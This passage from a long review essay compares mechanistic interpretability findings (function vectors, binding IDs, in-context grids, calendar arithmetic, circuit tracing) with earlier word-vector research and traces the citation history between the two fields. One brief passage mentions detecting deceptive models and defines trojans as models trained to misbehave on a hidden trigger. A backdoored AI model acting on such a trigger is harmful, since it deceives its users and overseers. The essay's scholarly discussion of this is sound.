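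|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The arithmetic comes from Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), and its success is similarly mixed. Word vectors have no counterpart to a vector that the model computes from examples and that makes later layers carry out a task.

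Function vectors explain only part of how models learn from examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reported that these vectors work mainly at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that attempts to use them without examples failed in Gemma 3 models. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced an earlier step in Gemma 2 2B. The lower layers add information from preceding examples to the representation of each example, and the higher layers combine these representations into a representation of the task.

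### Keeping track of who has what

Given a text that says Ann lives in France and Bob lives in Peru, a model has to represent which person lives in which country. An average of the text's word vectors would be the same if Ann lived in Peru and Bob lived in France.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that models attach a tag, or binding ID, to the activations of both members of a pair. If the text pairs *Ann* with *France* and *Bob* with *Peru*, the first pair gets one tag and the second pair gets another. To answer a question about Ann, the model selects the country with Ann's tag. The tags don't depend on the particular names or countries. On this account, swapping the stored activations for *France* and *Peru* should not change the model's answer about Ann to Peru, because the tags move with the activations.

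Smolensky's role vectors are tags too. He multiplied them with the words because he wanted to store a whole sentence in one object, and if he had added them, he could not have told which tag belonged to which word. A transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so it can add the tag. Using tags to solve the problem is therefore an old idea, but the finding that a network learns such tags from ordinary text has no counterpart in work on word vectors.

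Tags that depend on a pair's place in the list become less reliable as the list grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two other ways the model can find the answer. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the pair that contains the name in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer word, which works only if that word appears in the prompt. A researcher who finds one of these mechanisms may therefore have explained only some of the model's answers.

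### A grid that exists only in the prompt

Static vectors change only with retraining. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model's activations can take on a new arrangement while it processes a prompt. The researchers put 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *sand* and *math*, at random places on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words along a random walk on this grid, without mentioning a grid, so each word was a neighbor of the one before.

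After enough steps, Llama 3.1 8B mostly predicted words that were valid next steps. When the researchers averaged the activations for each word and plotted the first two principal components, the words formed the grid. In another test, they shuffled the days of the week around a ring. The usual order of the days still dominated the first two components, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

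Park, Lee and colleagues suggested that the model learns the grid and then uses it to predict the next word. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler explanation. If *bird* followed *apple* earlier in the walk, it must be a neighbor of *apple*, so induction heads can make valid predictions without any grid. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered the probability on valid words from about 0.90 to 0.40, while removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. Removing the induction heads left the grid visible in the plot, but removing the previous-token heads made it disappear.

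Previous-token heads might produce the grid as a side effect, because they add information about a neighbor to each word. In Arditi's simulation, every word starts with a random vector $e_i$ and receives the average of its neighbors' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j .$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$. One such step is enough to make the grid appear. For example, take four words on a ring, in the order A, B, C, D, with perpendicular starting vectors of length 1. After the step, A is (1, ½, 0, ½), B is (½, 1, ½, 0) and C is (0, ½, 1, ½). The cosine is now 0.67 between the neighbors A and B, and 0.33 between the opposite words A and C.

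Distributional semantics already had almost the same calculation. In random indexing, which Kanerva and colleagues introduced in 2000 as an alternative to LSA that needs less computation, each context gets a random vector, and a word's vector is the sum of the vectors for the contexts it occurs in. If the contexts are neighboring words, this is Arditi's formula without the word's own starting vector and the averaging. Random indexing on the prompt should therefore also recover the grid. The new finding is that a trained model does something similar in a single pass through the prompt, adding to what it learned about the words in training.

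Arditi's explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many steps, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model also infers the overall structure. When they mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words, the activations contained both shapes in perpendicular subspaces. Adding a grid-minus-ring direction shifted predictions toward the grid, while random directions had almost no effect.

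Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They copied a late activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, and the model then favored grid neighbors that had never occurred side by side in the ring prompt. But those neighbors could have occurred side by side in the grid prompt, so the copied activation may have contained a prediction that induction heads had made there.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use a grid of words they had learned from a walk through it. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid. Open models reached only about 40 percent accuracy on the four-by-four grid, although their activations reflected its layout. Some scored over 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the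 main obstacle. The activations reflected the grid less accurately during the examples than during the walk. Finding a shape in a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the model can reason with it, even when the shape is new to the model.

### Arithmetic on the calendar

The same question applies to months and days. Word counts are enough to arrange the months in a circle, and a circle seems useful for answering questions such as "what is two days after Monday?" Karkada and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that models use the circle this way.

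An offset can't answer such questions, for much the same reason that it can't produce opposites. If adding $v$ moved every month forward by one, adding it twelve times would lead back to the start, so $12v = 0$. A rotation would work. In the example with four seasons, where winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1) and summer at (−1, 0), the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns winter into spring and spring into summer. This is the kind of object that Baroni and Zamparelli used for adjectives. A table of word vectors can therefore contain everything the rotation needs, but something outside the table has to choose the matrix and apply it.

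In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about days. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the day questions right, about as many as by guessing, so having the circles is evidently not enough to answer the questions.

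For the larger models, they found the plane that contains the circle and moved the activation for *Monday*, for example, to the position of *Thursday*. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts to remove any other information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with the one for *Thursday*. When they tried points inside the circle, the angle determined which day the model used. This is good evidence that the model uses the circle to determine the day, and a study of word vectors alone could not have provided it.

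But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B reads the day from the circle and then calculates in some other way. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

Their evidence comes from copying part of an activation between prompts. When they copied the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the predicted number, such as 14, in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never output a month. When they copied the sum from 6 + 8 into a months question, the model answered *February*. The model could also add correctly but fail to convert the sum to a month. When it got a months question wrong, the part copied from that question still produced the correct sum (for example, 30 for twenty months after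 October) 63 percent of the time.

The addition takes place mainly in 28 neurons of layer 18, and the model uses the same neurons for days, hours and plain numbers. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 percent. Each neuron responds to the sum in a repeating pattern. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 4 and 14, and one with a period of 2 responds only to whether the sum is even or odd. Neurons with different periods together identify the sum. Their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 7 or 12.

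At the position where the model answers, the circle of months or days does not reappear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. This is compatible with the result of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle where the model reads the question, because moving *Monday* to *Thursday* there would change the number that goes into the sum. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so others may still rotate the circle. They also have not explained how their model turns 14 into February.

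The circle exists in word vectors, and the model's use of it as an input extends that finding. The addition has no counterpart in earlier work, and nobody could have predicted it from the geometry, which suggested a different method.

### From Dallas to Austin

These studies all began with a particular mechanism or task, whereas circuit tracing starts from a single prompt and looks for the features that led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, builds a replacement model in which transcoders replace the feedforward layers. It then draws an attribution graph of the active features. The arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

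The best-known example is from Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers *Austin*. In the graph, features for *Dallas* activate features for *Texas*. The word *capital* activates other features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these combine with the *Texas* features to produce *Austin*. Another path leads from *Dallas* to *Austin* without going through *Texas*.

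When the researchers replaced the *Texas* features with features for California, Claude answered *Sacramento*, so the intermediate step affects the answer. The correct answer, *Austin*, would prove little on its own, because the word often appears near *Dallas*, *Texas* and *capital*, and adding static vectors might well produce it too. Someone could also reach it by chaining two offsets, one from cities to states and another from states to capitals, but Claude arranges the steps itself.

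The direct path shows that a model can combine step-by-step reasoning with simple association. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that such mixtures are typical. They recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task instead of whether language models understand in general.

### What the circuits leave out

A replacement model only approximates the original. Anthropic reported that its best one chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. For a particular prompt, researchers can add the missing parts back as error terms, but then some arrows begin at nodes nobody can interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its authors tried.

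The first graphs also left attention patterns unexplained. They could show that information moved from *Dallas* to the end of the prompt, but not why a head had attended to *Dallas*. In July 2025, Anthropic added a way to explain attention through pairs of interacting features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses no replacement model and searches directly for the signals that make a head attend to a token.

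A circuit can be incomplete even when it reproduces the right answer. Suppose either of two paths is enough to produce *Austin*. A search that deletes everything it can without changing the output will delete one of them, and the remaining circuit will look complete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by distinguishing cases where either path is enough from cases where the model needs both.

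*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model is needed to reproduce its predictions. The team includes Baroni and Boleda, who had earlier worked on word vectors. A small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next words, but matching the rest of the distribution took many more components. A small circuit may therefore explain why *Austin* was the most likely next word without explaining the probabilities of less likely words.

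Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder has a different form from the network it imitates, so it is hard to relate its features to the weights that do the work. They split the weights themselves. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

and training favors parts of which only a few matter for any given input. It should then be possible to remove any combination of the other parts without changing the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and trains against them. This guards against backup paths better than removing everything at once, because it also tests what happens when only some of the supposedly unnecessary parts are gone.

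The resulting parts include attention computations spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest Llama 2 model.

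## The historical record: who knew and cited the earlier work

Strictly speaking, researchers rediscover a result only if they didn't know that someone else had found it. Their references can show that they knew, but a missing reference is harder to interpret, because people sometimes forget to cite work they know well.

### Two communities studying language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the complaints about rediscovery to the history of two groups. The older group, language-processing researchers, began looking for linguistic structure inside neural networks around 2016. They trained probes, studied single neurons and attention patterns, and examined the geometry of vectors. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track in 2020.

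The other group started in computer vision. Chris Olah introduced the term *mechanistic interpretability* in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image models. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The approach was new in computer vision. In 2021, several of these researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where the older group had been asking similar questions with similar methods for five years.

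Until mid-2023, the newer group shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers didn't know that this second community was growing. Newcomers to it were unlikely to come across the older work, since popular tutorials often started their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022. Machine learning in general paid little attention to research on language at the time. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any ACL conference.

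When the newer group began publishing at academic conferences, members of the older group complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Yoav Artzi compared a new result to an example about Florida in Levy and Goldberg's 2014 paper, and added that language models probably do the same thing much better. By the standard this report uses for other findings, Artzi was describing an extension of an earlier result. Such short posts show that people felt ignored, but they rarely compare experiments in enough detail to establish that the later one was redundant.

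In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that, in a popular guide, Neel Nanda credited the method to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

They also trace a line from arithmetic on word vectors to steering. Word2vec made this arithmetic popular, but in a footnote they credit distributional semantics with introducing it, citing Louwerse and Zwaan among others. They call the older method "Latent Semantic Allocation", which mixes up the names of latent semantic analysis and latent Dirichlet allocation. Although they criticize others for forgetting earlier work, the oldest reference in the footnote is to Turney's work in 2005, eight years after Landauer and Dumais published their synonym test and 32 years after Rumelhart and Abrahamson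 published the parallelogram rule.

Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the newer work as more than repetition. They note that earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. They also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. Many researchers from the older group now call their own work mechanistic, so the label no longer reliably shows which literature a paper comes from.

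### A charge from within AI safety

In a 2023 forum post, a critic who worked on AI safety argued that safety researchers had cut themselves off from the rest of the field and had reinvented or renamed several lines of work. The critic also said that some were advising newcomers to start a project instead of reading much of the literature.

The critic's main example was superposition. Since about 2012, other researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several properties of the data, and had developed methods for separating those properties. The critic considered much of the work on superposition to be the same research under another name. The critic also compared explaining a network's mechanism to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification, and compared detecting deceptive models to detecting trojans. Trojans are models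 deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a hidden trigger.

Several people disagreed in the comments. One wrote that groups often study the same idea under different names, and that their slightly different perspectives can be useful. This commenter added that, with hindsight, anyone can find a precedent for almost any paper. The critic's case would be stronger with an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's papers and reported similar experiments, but the critic had not produced one. Another argued that restating a known idea can be productive, because people don't immediately see everything that follows from what they know.

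The critic agreed that new framings can help but thought these had mainly caused confusion. The critic also thought the safety community was missing useful methods from research on disentanglement. The first commenter replied that it is normal for a field to have several vocabularies. The critic would need concrete cases of wasted work to show that isolation was doing harm.

The comparison with entanglement has a technical weakness. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that research on disentanglement typically looks for as many factors as a space has dimensions, whereas superposition involves more factors than dimensions. The work on word senses by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which the post also mentioned, is a better precedent. It meets the commenter's standard for the claim that vectors contain more meaningful directions than dimensions, but not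 for the later account of when a network will store features this way.

Another exchange under the post shows why missing references are hard to interpret. A reader pointed out that a method for testing explanations of neural networks resembled earlier work on causal abstraction. One of the method's developers replied that the team knew that work well and considered its own method different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it.

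### What the papers cite

The papers that made features and superposition well known cite research on word vectors, but they differ in how much they cite and what they credit it for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the least. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes the features that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet two years earlier, gives that research the most credit for the idea of superposition.

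| Paper | Research on word vectors that it cites | What it credits this research for |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022 | Mikolov and colleagues; Levy and Goldberg | Meaningful directions in word vectors |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Mikolov and colleagues; Faruqui and colleagues; Arora and colleagues; Subramanian and colleagues | Vector arithmetic; sparse coding and SAEs for word vectors |
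| Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023 | Louwerse and Zwaan; Gupta and colleagues | Earlier and, in their view, weaker evidence of geography in word vectors |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026 | Arora and colleagues; Faruqui and colleagues; Bolukbasi and colleagues | The modern notion of superposition; early sparse coding; directions for bias |

Anthropic's researchers cited the work on meaningful directions in word vectors from the start, so the charge of rediscovery is wrong there. It is also wrong about sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues describe their work as part of "a longer tradition" and state that Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. A year later, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) cited Subramanian and colleagues alongside a 2023 paper on language models as examples of the same approach.

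The clearest omission is in the September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition*. It traces the idea of superposition in neural networks to the group's own attempt to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, and to a 2019 study of how to store several models in one set of weights. It doesn't mention Arora and colleagues, who had published on superposition in word vectors six years earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* corrects this by crediting the modern notion of superposition to Arora and colleagues and to a 2016 essay on embeddings by Gabriel Goh. It adds that many early papers on embeddings anticipated current thinking in different language.

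Goh is also a possible link between the two lines of work. Elhage and colleagues trace their hypothesis to a 2020 article that Goh co-wrote about image models. Goh had worked on both embeddings and neurons, so the idea may have passed from one to the other through Goh without a citation, though the references alone aren't enough to tell.

*Toy Models of Superposition* cites 57 works, 13 of which were more than ten years old when it was published. Nine of the 13 are about compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from a small number of measurements. Three are about how brains or artificial networks encode information, and one is a book on the philosophy of mathematics. None of the 13 is about word meaning, so LSA and feature norms are missing. This is only one paper, but these omissions seem to have more to do with the earlier work's field than with its age.

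Knowledge of the older work also varied between teams. Another group that trained SAEs on language models posted its results on a forum without a related-work section. When a reader asked about this, one of the researchers said they had searched for earlier work on sparse coding of activations and found little beyond the study by Yun and colleagues. They may not have counted static word vectors as activations. Bricken and colleagues did count them, but the oldest word-vector study in their history of dictionary learning is by Faruqui and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues leave out the 2012 work on non-negative sparse embedding and the earlier use of independent component analysis on word counts.

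In a forum discussion about applying singular value decomposition to a transformer's weights, a reader recalled that LSA also gives interpretable dimensions, although its input is just a weighted table of word counts. The reader suggested being careful about inferring "semantic processing" from interpretable dimensions alone. Barenholtz later made much the same argument about decoding and supported it with experiments.

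References can also disappear from one paper to the next. Gurnee and Tegmark discuss earlier attempts to find geography in word vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites Gurnee and Tegmark for latitude and longitude in its review of evidence for "world models" in transformers, but it doesn't cite the earlier studies. It similarly traces steering to vector arithmetic in generative networks such as GANs, even though people had been doing arithmetic on word vectors since at least 2013. These omissions need not be deliberate, because authors cite the most recent relevant paper and readers who stop there never learn about the older ones.

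### Ideas from neuroscience and early neural networks

Some similarities between the two fields come from earlier work that both drew on. In connectionism, a research program that became influential in the 1980s, scientists modeled thinking with networks of simple units. One of its central ideas was the distributed representation, in which many units together represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this a classic idea in both connectionism and neuroscience and says that people often ask how superposition relates to it.

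The connectionists were never completely separate from the study of word meaning. David Rumelhart proposed the parallelogram model of analogy with Abrahamson in 1973 and later co-wrote the 1986 work on distributed representations with Hinton and McClelland.

Elhage and colleagues point out that *distributed* can mean two different things. They use an example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe, with sixteen possible objects that combine four shapes with four colors. A network could represent them in at least three ways:

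| Code | Neurons | How it represents a red triangle |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per object | 16 | The "red triangle" neuron is active |
| One neuron per property | 8 | The "red" and "triangle" neurons are active |
| Binary code | 4 | A pattern such as 0110 |

The eight-neuron code is distributed because it represents an object as a combination of independent properties, which resembles the claim that activations are sums of features. The binary code is distributed because it represents more objects than it has neurons, which resembles superposition.

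The binary code fails when two objects appear together. Suppose one object's pattern is 0001 and another's is 0010. If both are present and their active neurons combine, the result is 0011, which stands for a third object. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions has the same problem when two non-neighboring features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues see their focus on how often features occur together as a notable difference from the neuroscience they had read. They don't claim to have invented distributed codes.

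Sparse coding came from neuroscience too. Olshausen and Field proposed it in the 1990s as a possible strategy of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual information. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that interpretability researchers have reversed the role of the neurons. In the original theory, the activity of neurons was the sparse code that explained natural images. With an SAE, the activity of artificial neurons is the data to be explained, and the features are the sparse code.

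This shared source explains why the loss functions for word vectors and SAEs look so similar. Researchers applying sparse coding to words and to activations could have arrived at nearly the same formula without copying each other. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues already described finding features as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Bricken and colleagues write that their method of decomposing activations "is not new" and is mathematically identical to dictionary learning, a more general name for such methods.

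The encoder probably didn't come from SPINE either. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods before settling on an autoencoder, and they credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on that approach. They chose it partly for speed and partly because they worried that a more powerful search might find features that the model itself can't access. That concern doesn't apply to a table of word vectors.

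The researchers who brought SAEs to language models came to the method by their own route, and they cited the people who had used it on word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues still deserve credit for using it that way six years earlier.

### Citing earlier work and learning from it

Saphra and Wiegreffe are concerned about credit, but they also argue that interpretability researchers are repeating old debates, such as whether a correlation between a vector and a property shows that a model uses the property. By 2016, critics of word vectors had noticed that some interesting properties of the vectors didn't predict how well programs using the vectors would perform. A 2017 study found that the geometry of word vectors depends heavily on how frequent the words are, as well as what they mean.

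Research on probes produced a similar warning. In 2018 and 2019, natural language processing researchers found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a high score could reflect the probe or the data rather than anything the network had learned.

Bricken and colleagues ran a comparable check on their SAE, using a transformer with random weights. The median feature from the random network got a higher automated score than the median feature from the trained one, partly because many of the random network's features responded to a single token. When people rated the features by hand, the trained network scored higher. Bricken and colleagues don't present this check as a lesson from the older research on probes, but it serves the same purpose, and they published the result even though it made their automated scores look less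 impressive.

Gurnee and Tegmark cited the earlier work on geography in word vectors but didn't use word vectors as a baseline. Barenholtz ran that comparison three years later.
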